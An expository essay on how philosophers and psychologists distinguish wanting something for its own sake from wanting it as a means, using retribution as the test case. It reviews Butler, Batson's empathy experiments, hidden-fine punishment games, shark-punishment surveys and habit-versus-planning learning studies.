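# How to tell what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means, with retribution as the test case

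## What it means to want something for its own sake

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want because they believe it leads to something else they want. Freedom from pain is a standard example of a terminal value, and money is a standard example of an instrumental one. Philosophers call a desire for a terminal value an ultimate or intrinsic desire.

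People punish those who wrong them, often at some loss to themselves, and the punishment often does some good because it may deter the offender and others. It is therefore unclear whether people want punishment for its own sake or for the good it does. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed several ways to find out, but they disagree about what the results mean.

### Desires that rest on beliefs

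The usual way of making the distinction exact comes from an old debate over whether anyone ever acts unselfishly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* starts from a simple picture of practical reasoning as a causal process, in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. Someone wants an espresso, believes the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire can combine with another belief to produce another desire, and so on until she wants to do something she can do directly. Every desire that arises this way is instrumental, meaning that she has it because she thinks satisfying it will get her something else she wants.

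If every desire rested on a belief about what satisfying it would bring, plus a desire for that further thing, the chain of desires would either run on forever or loop back on itself. So some desires must lack this kind of support, and those are the terminal ones. This argument gives good reason to think that people have terminal values, but it doesn't show which values are terminal.

The reasoning that produces a desire may not be what sustains it, which complicates the phrase "produce or sustain". Suppose a man takes up running to lose weight, and is still running ten years after he stopped caring about his weight. Reasoning produced his desire to run, but no belief about weight sustains it any longer. It would be odd to insist that he still wants to run as a means. To tell whether someone now wants something for its own sake, we should look at what currently sustains the desire.

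A desire can be both terminal and instrumental, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), and this matters a good deal for punishment. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. Calling a value terminal therefore means that the person wants the thing at least partly for itself, though they may also want it for other reasons.

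People can also want something because it is part of an end they value, rather than a means to it. Suppose a drunk in the street wakes someone up, and she decides not to shout at him because she wants to be civil and tolerant. Keeping quiet is itself part of being civil, not a way to bring about civility later. Philosophers call her wish to keep quiet a realizer desire. Someone who wants justice done, and who regards punishing a thief as justice being done, is in much the same position. She wants the thief punished because she wants justice, but it would be a mistake to call that wish instrumental, because she is not waiting for the punishment to bring about some later result.

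### A theft and its explanations

Suppose a woman has 70 pence and a stranger has 50. The stranger takes 20 pence from her, so she now has 50 and he has 70. She can pay 10 pence to make him lose 30. The 30 pence would disappear, so she would get none of it back, but she still chooses to pay.

The sums come from an experiment in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026), which offered this choice and five variants of it to 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States.

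She may have paid for retribution, wanting the thief to suffer because he deserves it, whatever follows. In that case, his getting his due is a terminal value for her, and being fined is what getting his due consists of. Or she may have paid for deterrence, wanting fewer thefts, by him or by others, and believing that the fine will help. The fine is then instrumental, and her wish for it depends on her belief about how thieves respond to fines.

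Watching her pay will not settle which it is. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, explain why. Any punishment that the offender hears about hurts him, and it also tells him that he broke a rule and that somebody is prepared to punish him for it. One act serves both aims. (Their own experiment got round this by letting people punish offenders who would never find out.)

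The same difficulty comes up with kindness. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, imagines a man called Omar who warns a stranger, Kima, that the floor ahead is slippery. Omar would give the same warning whether he wanted to keep her from falling or to avoid the guilt he would feel if she fell. Asking him may not help much, since those who suspect a hidden motive generally hold that people are often unaware of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes.

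Watching the victim for longer doesn't necessarily show which motive she has, either. In the study by Claessens and colleagues, each participant played six games and decided in each whether to pay if the other player stole and whether to pay if he did not. The researchers set out beforehand how a "deterrent" player and a "revenge" player would act. The two patterns differ in only one of the twelve decisions, the case where a computer decides that the other player will take the money. The deterrent player keeps her 10 pence because there is no choice to discourage, while the revenge player pays because the other player still gained by her loss.

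Even that one difference may not help answer the question about retribution. A person who punishes because wrongdoers deserve it has no reason to punish someone who did nothing wrong, so she would also keep her 10 pence. A victim who cares only about desert and one who cares only about deterrence could therefore make identical choices in all six games.

A third explanation is that the woman may pay because she dislikes having less than the other player, regardless of what he deserves or whether he will steal again. Once she has paid, both have exactly 40 pence. Claessens and colleagues found a fair amount of support for this explanation. Among people whose twelve decisions fitted a pattern exactly, 265 followed one of two patterns of evening out the payoffs, while a total of 50 followed patterns of deterrence, revenge or enforcing a general rule against stealing. These counts are a rough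 guide at best, because the largest group, 873 people, never paid, and another 816 fitted none of the patterns.

A dislike of inequality cannot fully explain why victims punish, though. In an earlier version of the game, Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, gave some victims a fine that cost the thief only as much as it cost them, so using it could not close the gap between them. Of the victims who had ended up with less than the thief, 10% imposed the fine anyway, compared with 3% of players whose partner had taken nothing. When the fine cost the thief three times what it cost the victim, the figures were 34% and 4%. Some victims evidently want something besides equal payoffs. The figures do not show whether they want the thief to suffer or hope that losing money will make the thief behave better with the next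 stranger.

### Butler on revenge

A cynic might say that the woman pays for the pleasure of seeing the thief lose, so her real aim is her own enjoyment. Bishop Joseph Butler gave the classic reply in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726).

Butler granted that every desire a person has is her own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it. But if that made an action self-interested, every action would be, and people would need new words for the obvious difference between a man who coolly works out what is to his advantage and one who, from revenge or friendship, "runs upon certain ruin" to harm or help somebody else. Butler kept the name self-love for the general desire for one's own happiness. He counted revenge and friendship among the particular passions, each of which has some external thing as its object.

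On this view, the pleasure depends on the desire. People enjoy swallowing food but not stones because they have an appetite for one and not the other. Likewise, the fine would give the woman no satisfaction unless she already wanted the thief to pay.

The goal of benevolence is another person's good, and the goal of resentment, Butler wrote, is another person's harm. So someone who takes revenge is pursuing neither her own good nor anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one of the earliest examples of a desire that is neither selfish nor altruistic. Evidence against selfishness is therefore not enough to show concern for others. A victim who pays to punish a thief and gains nothing by it may be protecting the next victim, or she may simply want the thief to suffer.

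How far does Butler's argument reach? Less far, I would have to say on the cynic's behalf, than its reputation suggests.

The woman's pleasure at the fine shows that she wanted it, but she would also be pleased if she wanted it purely to discourage thieves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cautions that Butler's version of the argument may be too ambitious. A man who ruins himself to bring down an enemy loses only the private benefit, and he may still believe that his neighbours will be safer. Butler's example is therefore good evidence that the motive isn't self-interest, but rather poor evidence that it isn't deterrence for the sake of others.

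### A motive and its function

Even if biologists established that people have a taste for revenge because those of their ancestors who hit back suffered fewer thefts, it would not follow that people want revenge as a means of deterrence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about parents, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection might well favour parents who want their children to thrive for the children's own sake, because such parents leave more descendants. The desire would then have an evolutionary function but still be terminal, and the parents need never have thought about leaving descendants. On the practical-reasoning account, a desire is instrumental only if one of the person's own beliefs supports it, and the fact that a desire helped her ancestors reproduce is not one of her beliefs.

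The word "ultimate" makes the confusion worse. Philosophers use it for what a person wants for its own sake, while biologists use it for the evolutionary function of a trait and call the psychology that produces the behaviour "proximate". Claessens and colleagues follow the biologists, so they would call a wish for revenge proximate even if the person wants revenge for its own sake.

Players in Bone and Raihani's experiment were anonymous and met only once, so a victim could not hope to change how the thief treated her in future. Bone and Raihani suggest that a desire for revenge in this setting may still come from a psychology that evolved to deter cheats. If so, deterrence explains why people have the desire, but the desire is for the thief's loss.

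Butler made much the same distinction in theological terms. He observed that settled resentment responds to wrongdoing, not to mere harm. It grows when the offender owed the victim friendship, and shrinks when he acted by mistake or under strong temptation. Even readers of a made-up story want the villain punished, although the punishment would protect nobody. Yet Butler held that God gave us this resentment to prevent and remedy injury, as "a weapon put into our hands by nature".

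### Three questions in one

The question of whether the woman wants the thief's punishment for its own sake can mean three things, and each meaning has a separate test.

The question can be whether her motive depends on a belief about the fine's results. The payoff-removal test is to remove the supposed benefit, make sure she knows it has gone, and see whether she still pays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an instrumental desire gets its strength partly from how useful the means appears to be, so a fine that she thinks is useless should lose its appeal. The appeal may last for a while if she is relying on a stored value, a worth that she attaches to punishing because of its past results and uses without recalculating. Butler asked whether offenders usually come to justice because their victims coolly consider the security of society or because their victims are indignant,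 and he feared there was no doubt that it was indignation.

The question can also be whether she stands by the motive. Philosophers call desires about one's own desires second-order desires. The woman may want the thief to suffer, for no further reason, and wish that she did not. The test here is reflective endorsement, which means that she would still approve of the motive after full information and careful thought. Butler thought it good that resentment brings offenders to justice, but he wished that people would act "from a better principle, reason and cool reflection". People can also endorse a desire that is purely instrumental, as most do with their wish to see a dentist.

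A person may disapprove of her own motive only because of its effects, since second-order desires are often instrumental themselves. Someone may want to lose the urge to shout at a drunk only because the drunk might throw rocks at her window. Similarly, the woman may regret her vindictiveness only because it keeps costing her 10 pence, in which case her regret is little evidence of what she thinks of revenge itself.

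Finally, the question can be whether the thing she wants is worth wanting, for example whether it is good that a thief should suffer even when nobody is safer for it. She might want this for its own sake, approve of wanting it, and still be wrong that it is good. The test for this question is to examine where her judgement came from. Debunking arguments rest on the claim that a judgement loses its support if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

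Butler made the kind of inference that such an argument attacks. He wrote that everyone feels indignation at villainy, and he took this feeling to show that vice really does deserve punishment. He could trust the feeling because he believed that a good God had put it there. Someone who thinks it came from natural selection needs another reason to trust it, because a feeling could spread by keeping thieves away whether or not thieves deserve to suffer. Without such a reason, the woman loses her grounds for thinking that the thief deserves the fine, but she may still want him to pay it, and want this for its own sake.

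## The first test: does the motive persist when its payoff is removed?

People use a rough version of the payoff-removal test when they suspect that someone's friendliness has an ulterior motive. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) give the example of two colleagues, Suzie, who loves music, and Frank, who has money. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert, and her behaviour fits both. After lunch she finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail, so she no longer needs Frank to take her. If she then walks past him to invite John, Frank can be fairly sure that she was attentive because she wanted to go to a concert.

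The social psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments on helping that became the model for this kind of test. He compares a single act with two possible goals to one equation with two unknowns. A second situation, in which the person can reach one goal without the other, may show which goal they are after. The researcher therefore lists everything the person might be after, changes the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves one of those goals, and sees whether the behaviour continues. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article for general readers, mentions a student who shows an interest in a course but may only want a good grade. If the student stays interested after the grading is over, the researcher can rule out the grade as the goal.

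People give up a means when it looks useless or when they can get the end without it, but they can't bypass the end itself in the same way. But even after marks are given, a student who thinks the teacher may still change them has as much reason as before to look interested.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson wanted to know whether people who feel empathy for someone in distress help for that person's sake. By empathy he means sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards somebody in need. Researchers already knew that people help more when they feel it. Egoists, who hold that every terminal value is some benefit to oneself, can accept this finding. On their account, watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and the helper's terminal value is her own relief, with helping as a means to it.

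Someone who helps a suffering person only to relieve her own distress could also get relief by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, in which students watched another student, Elaine, over what they believed was closed-circuit television. They were actually watching a recording, and Elaine was acting. In it, she did a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, and she clearly found them hard to bear. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. The assistant suggested that the student watching might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked whether the student was willing.

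The researchers told some students that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could leave. They also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the students saw answers that closely matched their own, and the rest saw very different ones. People tend to feel more for those who resemble them, so this raised or lowered the students' empathy for her.

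If students with high empathy help in order to feel better, fewer of them should help when they can simply leave. If they help for Elaine's sake, leaving is no use to them, because she will go on getting shocks, and they should help about equally often either way. Egoists and their opponents expect the same of students with low empathy, who should help less when leaving is easy. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

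| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Hard escape | 64% | 82% |

Students with high empathy helped no less when they were free to leave, while students with low empathy helped less. The second result is just as important to the argument, because without it a sceptic could have said that the offer to leave tempted nobody.

The pattern recurred in further experiments that used a second way of varying escape and a second kind of need. In one study, though, the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels, and even students who reported a good deal of empathy helped less when they could leave. Batson had expected this, since a person can care about Elaine for her own sake and still care more about avoiding severe pain. So if the behaviour continues without the payoff, the payoff was not the whole motive,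 but if it stops, the person may still have had another motive that was too weak to outweigh the drawbacks.

A more awkward objection is that leaving the room may not bring relief. Someone who walked away from her mother in grave distress would keep thinking about her, and students who felt strongly for Elaine may have expected the same. If so, letting them leave did not remove the payoff. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget the victim fairly easily.

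### Shame, guilt and the pleasure of helping

Relief from an unpleasant sight is only one selfish payoff of helping. To remove any of the others as a reason to help, a researcher has to let people get it without helping, and each payoff requires a different method. This is why Batson's programme took more than twenty experiments in its first ten years.

Students had to tell the experimenter if they refused to help Elaine, so those who helped may have done so for fear of what he would think. Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) therefore designed a study in which nobody would know if a participant refused. Participants read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend, and could then offer to spend time with her. In the secret version, the notes came in a sealed envelope. Participants returned their answers in a second sealed envelope to a professor who had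 presumably never read the notes, and Janet would not find out that anyone had been asked. Participants who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings still offered more help than those who had tried to read her notes objectively.

Secrecy doesn't protect people from guilt, because they still know they refused to help. Batson and colleagues (1988) instead gave participants excuses for not helping. They reasoned that someone who helps only to avoid feeling guilty will refuse if she has a good excuse. In one study, a pledge form showed either that five of the last seven people had agreed to help or that only two had. In another, participants could work on a task that won them raffle tickets or on one that spared a fellow student electric shocks. Some learned that most people preferred the kind of task that won the tickets, which gave them an innocent-looking reason to choose it.

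One of these studies let people volunteer to take someone else's shocks if they first passed a qualifying test. If most students fail the test, a volunteer can do badly on purpose without feeling guilty. When people believed the standard was hard, those with low empathy did worse than when they believed it was easy, while those with high empathy did better.

Excuses remove the penalty for not helping, but they leave the rewards of praise and pride. Only people who help earn those rewards, so the researchers removed the threat without the participants' help. They told participants that they would be able to save someone from shocks, and later told half of them that by chance they would not. Some participants in each half then learned that the threat of shocks had gone anyway. People with high empathy felt better when the other person was safe, whether or not they had helped.

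An egoist can reply that participants were looking forward to sharing in the victim's relief, a pleasure they would get whoever did the rescuing. Smith, Keating and Stotland (1989) tried to remove this payoff by telling some participants that they would never hear how things turned out. Their two analyses supported opposite conclusions, and Batson and Shaw put little confidence in either. Batson's own group offered people a second interview with someone in need, after telling them that the chance of a big improvement in her situation was 20%, 50% or 80%. People who want to share in good news should be keener to listen as the odds rise, but those with high empathy showed no such trend.

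Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. The obvious test is to promise participants something else that will cheer them up, whether or not they help. Schaller and Cialdini (1988) did this and reported what they admitted was weak support for their explanation. Two similar studies by Batson's group found that the promise did not eliminate the link between empathy and helping. Batson and Shaw conclude that the explanation is probably wrong, but acknowledge that they may be mistaken.

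By 1991 they thought they had ruled out every major selfish explanation, which left altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this was premature. Many people believe in a God who sees everything and punishes the callous, so they may still expect punishment when a sealed envelope hides their choice from other people. A much larger online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) confirmed that empathy leads to helping, but egoists can accept that finding.

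People may also help for reasons that are neither selfish nor altruistic, such as wanting to uphold a principle of justice. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that anyone upholds a moral principle as an end in itself, and none that ruled it out. If people want retribution for its own sake, it is a motive of this sort.

### Fines that the offender never learns about

Deterrence is the obvious payoff to remove from punishment, and Crockett and colleagues removed it by hiding the fine from the offender. A fine he never learns about can hardly deter him or anyone else.

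The subjects were 111 men, on average 23 years old, who came to the economics laboratory at the University of Zurich. Each played 54 one-shot games as the punisher, with different anonymous partners every time. In each game, the punisher and a bystander start with 5 Swiss francs each, which they can entrust to a third player, the trustee. Whatever they entrust grows to between two and six times its size. The trustee then chooses whether to return nothing, a quarter or half of the enlarged stake to one of them, while a computer sets what the other gets back. Finally, the punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any amount of it on fining the trustee, who loses 20 centimes for every 10 the punisher spends.

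The punisher is the victim if the trustee cheats him, and a third party if the trustee cheats the bystander. Earlier studies had compared victims in two-player games with third parties in three-player games, which was a problem because people punish differently when they have an audience. Crockett and colleagues used three players in both cases.

In the open games, the trustee would learn whether the punisher had fined him and by how much, but in the hidden games he would lose the money without being told. He couldn't work out the fine from his earnings, because he didn't know how much he had received in total or how much the computer had sent back. The punishers had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing, so they knew that the trustee would learn nothing from a hidden fine. The other players were real people whose choices had been collected in advance, and the researchers paid out one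 game at random for each punisher.

A hidden fine could still come from spite, meaning a wish to make other people worse off whatever they have done, or from a dislike of seeing the trustee end up with more. The researchers therefore included games in which the computer decided both returns. The trustee's earnings were the same as in the other games, but he had done nothing wrong. The motives predict different results:

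| Punisher's motive | Open games | Hidden games | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Larger fines for unfair returns | No difference | No difference |
| Retribution | Larger fines for unfair returns | Larger fines for unfair returns | No difference |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Larger fines for unfair returns | Larger fines for unfair returns | Larger fines for unfair returns |

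The punishers fined unfair trustees more than fair ones in the hidden games. The next table gives the effect size as Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of an unfair return on punishment | Victims: whether to fine | Victims: amount spent | Third parties: whether to fine | Third parties: amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open games | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
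| Hidden games | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The evidence is stronger for victims than for third parties. In the hidden games, the effect on whether third parties fined the trustee at all was statistically significant, but the effect on how much they spent just missed the usual threshold (*p* = .052).

Spite and a dislike of inequality could not explain all of the hidden fines, because victims imposed more of them when the trustee had chosen the return than when the computer had chosen the same one (*d* of about 0.6). Third parties did so only when the bystander got nothing back. Victims spent more on hidden fines than third parties did when the trustee had deliberately returned nothing, but not when the computer had made the choice. Losing the money oneself seems to strengthen the wish for retribution in particular, since the chance to tell the trustee about the fine made about as much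 difference to third parties as to victims.

Deterrence probably mattered as well, because the punishers fined more often and spent more in the open games. An open fine also lets the punisher express his disapproval to the trustee, which may be a payoff in itself. The results therefore fit a mixture of motives much better than a pure desire for either retribution or deterrence. They come only from young men in one city. They are also averages, so we can't tell from them how many of the 111 wanted retribution at all.

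Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, adapted the game for 238 German schoolchildren aged 9 to 12. Each child had ten coins to spend on fining another child, who had 24 coins while a third child had only 6. When the better-off child had shared fairly and had more only through luck, the children spent 4.55 coins on average. When the better-off child had shared unfairly, they spent 5.10 if nobody would hear of the fine, 6.18 if the fined child would, and 6.38 if only a bystander would.

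On these figures, retribution was worth about half a coin (*d* = 0.19), and each form of deterrence was worth more than one. The children would have spent most of what they spent on hidden fines anyway, to even things out. But they were only imagining the game. They also all made the four decisions in the same order, from the lucky child to the watching bystander, so some of the increase may reflect that order. The test also depends on each child understanding who would learn what, which the researchers did not check.

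### What the punishers said about their motives

After the games, Crockett and colleagues asked the punishers how much various motives had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated deterrence at 3.06 on average and retribution at 1.75.

Men who rated deterrence highly tended to spend more on open fines than on hidden ones (*r* = .42). But a man's answers about retribution did not predict his retributive behaviour, measured as how much more he spent on hidden fines when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice (*r* = .02). Nor did they predict anything else about how he punished.

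Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may not know their own motives or may be reluctant to admit to an unattractive one. Either would support Batson's view that asking people is not a way to find out what they ultimately want. But if hidden fines came from something other than retribution, we would also expect them to be unrelated to what people say about retribution. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation whether the men misjudged themselves or the researchers mislabelled the behaviour.

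### Sharks and the seriousness of a crime

Psychologists had claimed to find retributive motives well before anyone tried hidden fines. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) asked people to choose punishments for crimes described to them. People based their choices heavily on how serious the crime was and on any extenuating circumstances, but hardly at all on how often such crimes go undetected or how much publicity the punishment would get. This looks like retribution if seriousness matters to retribution and not to deterrence. In a preliminary survey, 76% of people had indeed said that the amount of harm was most relevant to retribution, and 16% had said deterrence.

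Goodwin and Benforado (2015), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, objected that the survey had made people choose one or the other. They instead asked 121 Americans to rate each factor's importance for both purposes, from 1 to 5. The amount of harm scored 4.43 for retribution and 4.46 for deterrence. The offender's motivation scored 3.81 and 3.67, not a significant difference. For both purposes, participants rated these two factors as more important than detection, publicity or how common the crime is.

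Anyone who wants to prevent crime will be keenest to prevent the worst crimes, so a juror who is harsher on murderers than on thieves could be aiming at either retribution or prevention. Carlsmith and colleagues had varied many features of the crime, but they had never removed the possibility of deterrence.

Goodwin and Benforado removed deterrence as a reason to punish by asking about animals. Sharks don't learn that another shark was killed for attacking someone, so the killing can't deter them. When the researchers asked 204 people whether killing a shark that had attacked a human would deter other sharks, average agreement was 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 9. Killing the shark also can't teach it to behave differently. The only practical reason left is incapacitation, which means physically stopping an offender from doing it again.

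People have treated animals as if they deserved punishment. In 1386, after a sow had bitten a child in the face and arms, a court in Falaise, France, sentenced the sow to matching injuries on its head and forelegs, and then to hanging.

In one of Goodwin and Benforado's studies, 253 people read about attacks by a shark, a bull, a pit bull and a human bomber. Support for killing the attacker was lowest when it had only damaged property, higher when it had killed a dog, higher still when it had killed a homeless man, and highest when it had killed a ten-year-old girl. This held after the researchers allowed for how dangerous people thought the attacker was, even though a shark that can kill a grown man is, if anything, more dangerous than one that has killed a child.

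In another study, 153 students rated how much two almost identical sharks deserved to die. They gave 3.64 out of 9 to the shark that had killed someone and 1.70 to the one that had not.

The best evidence comes from cases in which the shark would die anyway and the only question was how much it should suffer. A painless death incapacitates a shark as effectively as a painful one. Yet 407 people accepted more pain for a guilty shark than for an innocent one (2.75 against 1.74 out of 9, *d* = 0.63). In a separate study, 500 people accepted more pain for a shark that had killed a girl than for one that had killed a man who had secretly abused children (2.89 against 2.08, *d* = 0.49).

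Goodwin and Benforado doubt that people hoped to deter human criminals, because a newspaper might report the capture of a shark but would hardly report how much its death hurt. Nor can the answers have been only a way of expressing sympathy for the victim, because people treated the guilty and innocent sharks differently even though the victim was the same in both cases. Sympathy might still explain why the shark that killed the girl fared worse than the one that killed the abuser.

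The researchers also asked participants how important it was to avenge the victim. The answers statistically accounted for the differences in how much pain people accepted, while ratings of danger did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants answered the vengeance questions just before the pain questions and may have wanted to be consistent.

All of these averages are well below the middle of the scale, and Goodwin and Benforado describe the motive as widespread but possibly "low-level". Participants also gave up nothing by condemning a shark. The Zurich experiment is stronger in this respect because the punishers gave up real money.

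It is also unclear whether this is retribution. Only a wrongdoer can deserve punishment, and few people think that a shark can tell right from wrong. Goodwin and Benforado suggest that, after a killing, people see something like intention in the animal, but they did not test this. If people don't see any intention, they may just want to hit back at whatever did the harm, which is a cruder motive than wanting justice but still not deterrence.

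### What a persisting motive proves

The men in Zurich gave up money to fine people who would never know about it. Anyone who thinks punishers want only to deter has to explain why they did that. But the men may still have wanted the fine as a means to something else, because removing one payoff leaves any others in place.

A hidden fine could still calm the punisher's anger, let him think of himself as someone who stands up to cheats, or please a God who sees it. Batson's group designed separate experiments to test for the equivalent payoffs of helping. Crockett and colleagues dealt with deterrence, spite and the dislike of inequality, but they didn't offer the punishers another way to calm down or a good excuse for letting the trustee off.

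Some of these other explanations count more strongly against retribution than others. If a man fines cheats only to feel calmer, calm is the terminal value and the fine is a means to it. But Butler would point out that the fine may calm him only because he already wanted the cheat to pay. If he fines cheats because he accepts a norm that cheats should pay, his wish to fine them is a realizer desire, not an instrumental one. He might also be acting on a stored value, which psychologists test for in the laboratory with outcome devaluation.

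The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguish the question of whether the wish to harm someone is selfish from the "harder" question of whether anybody ever has that wish as an end in itself. Hidden fines help with the harder question by ruling out one further purpose, preventing later wrongs. Ruling out every further purpose would require a complete list of them, and Batson's critics were still adding to his list decades after his first experiments.

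## The objection that a persisting motive may be a stored shortcut

Another objection applies even if the list is complete. The payoff-removal test relies on people dropping a means once they know it is useless, but people don't always work out what their actions will bring. A woman who has often found it useful to stand up to cheats may come to treat it as a good thing to do, and keep doing it even when it does no good. Her motive would then persist without the payoff, although she never wanted punishment for its own sake.

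Daily life gives people many chances to learn this. They have to go on dealing with the neighbours, colleagues and relatives who cheat them, and a neighbour who has been punished may behave better next time. A habit of punishing neighbours could easily carry over to a stranger, or to a player in a Zurich laboratory who will never learn of his fine. So we should expect people to impose hidden fines if they want retribution, but also if punishing is a proxy, something they pursue because it has usually gone together with better treatment.

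The shortcut objection is harder to answer than the suggestion that the men in Zurich were calming their anger or pleasing God. Each of those explanations depends on a payoff that a researcher could in principle remove. A stored shortcut needs no present payoff, so removing more payoffs won't rule one out.

### Two ways to value an action

The objection borrows a distinction from machine learning. Suppose a program has to find its way through a maze to a square with a reward. One method, which computer scientists call model-based learning, is to build a map. The program records where each move leads and what it finds there, then compares the possible routes and takes the best. If the reward disappears and the program registers the change, it can alter its route at once. But comparing routes takes a lot of computation, because the number of routes grows very quickly with the size of the maze.

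Model-free learning doesn't use the map. The program keeps one number for each move it can make from each square, showing how well that move has turned out so far. After each move, it shifts that move's number part of the way towards the result. Since the reward may be many moves away, the program also treats a high number on the next square as a good result. The last move before the reward gains value first, then the move before that, and so on back to the entrance. By the end the program gets through the maze quickly, but it has stored only a high number for turning east at the third square, with no record that this turn leads to a reward.

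One program uses a stored value, and the other uses its map to recompute the value. The two may behave identically until the reward disappears.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, credit the psychologist Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett, who led the Zurich experiment, with applying this distinction to morality. In Cushman and Crockett's view, people making moral decisions sometimes reason about consequences and sometimes go by how well an action has turned out on average.

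Cushman used the idea to explain a puzzle. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five, but few think it acceptable to push a man in front of the trolley to save the same five. A recomputed value favours saving the five in both cases. But pushing people has usually had bad results since childhood, while flipping switches has had no consistent result, so a stored value would count against only the push. If this is right, people should also recoil from an action that usually hurts someone, even when they know that this time it will hurt nobody.

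### Violence that hurts nobody

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this with harmless simulated violence. They asked people to bring a hammer down on the shin of a man who had a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg, and to smash a rubber hand at the end of his sleeve with a rock. The participants also fired a heavy replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Before each action, the experimenter stressed that it was pretend and would do no harm.

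A second group watched somebody else do these things. A third made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured how far each person's blood vessels tightened, which is a bodily sign of stress. These are the average changes from a resting level:

| | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performing pretend violence | 75 | 47 |
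| Watching pretend violence | 34 | 10 |
| Performing harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

People who dislike violence only for its results should react about as strongly to watching it as to doing it, because the result is the same. But those who performed the actions reacted more strongly than those who watched. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the action itself, and that they acquire this aversion because such actions so often accompany someone's distress.

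The difference appeared even while participants were waiting to perform or watch their first action. But that action was always the hammer blow, and participants about to swing a hammer at a man's leg might reasonably have worried about missing the pipe. The two groups also reported feeling about equally bad afterwards, so the only evidence for an extra aversion comes from the blood-vessel readings, which the researchers had to discard for 33 of their 108 participants.

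Presumably very few of these people had ever shot anyone. If their aversion to firing the replica was a stored value, they must have learned it from films or from what others had told them. Other experiments suggest that people learn values by watching and by instruction. This supports the objection, because someone could learn to value punishment from childhood stories in which the villain is punished.

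The aversion was measurable, but only one participant refused to do any of the actions. To explain the hidden fines, a stored value would have to be strong enough to make people give up money.

### Coins that nobody can keep

Outcome devaluation tests whether a stored value can keep an animal performing an action after it stops wanting the outcome. In the classic version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then let it eat until it loses interest in food and put it back beside the lever. A rat that presses because it expects food should leave the lever alone, but under some conditions the rat starts pressing again.

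Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tried this on 90 people who played an online game for gold and silver coins worth 25 cents each. In each round a player paid one cent to choose between two patterns, and the choice led to one of two boxes, which might contain a coin. Gold coins went into one container and silver coins into another, and the players knew that a full container could hold no more coins.

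After 200 rounds and a few more without feedback, the researchers announced that one of the containers was full, so coins of that colour would no longer add to a player's earnings. Players then had ten rounds for each colour in which the game no longer showed what the boxes contained, so they had to rely on what they had learned earlier. A player who was thinking about results would sit out the rounds for the worthless coins and save a cent each time.

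Gillan and colleagues scored each player by subtracting the number of rounds played for worthless coins from the number played for good ones. The scores clustered around 10, for people who stopped paying for the worthless coins altogether, and around 0, for people who paid for both colours equally often.

To check whether the second group had simply missed the announcement, the researchers had given everyone four seconds to grab coins from a display of both colours. On average, people took 5.4 of the good coins and 0.6 of the worthless ones. How well a player avoided the worthless coins in the display did not predict whether she had stopped paying for them in the game, so people can evidently keep paying for coins that they would not choose to pick up.

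The earlier rounds also showed how each player had been learning. Each pattern led to its usual box 70% of the time and to the other box 30%. Suppose a player chooses the left-hand pattern, lands in the box it seldom leads to, and finds a coin there. A player using a map of the game will switch to the right-hand pattern, which is more likely to lead back to that box, while a player relying on stored values will choose the left-hand pattern again because it has just led to a coin. Players who made more use of a map were more likely to stop paying for worthless coins, and those who kept paying showed no sign of using one. A second experiment with 95 new people, who had to choose between the two colours, gave similar results.

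This is the best evidence for the objection, because these people kept up a behaviour after its payoff had gone, and we have good reason to think they no longer wanted what it brought. However, Gillan and colleagues point out that outcome devaluation cannot show whether someone persists because her habits are strong or because her planning is weak. A cent is also very little to lose, and attempts to train habits of this kind in people often fail.

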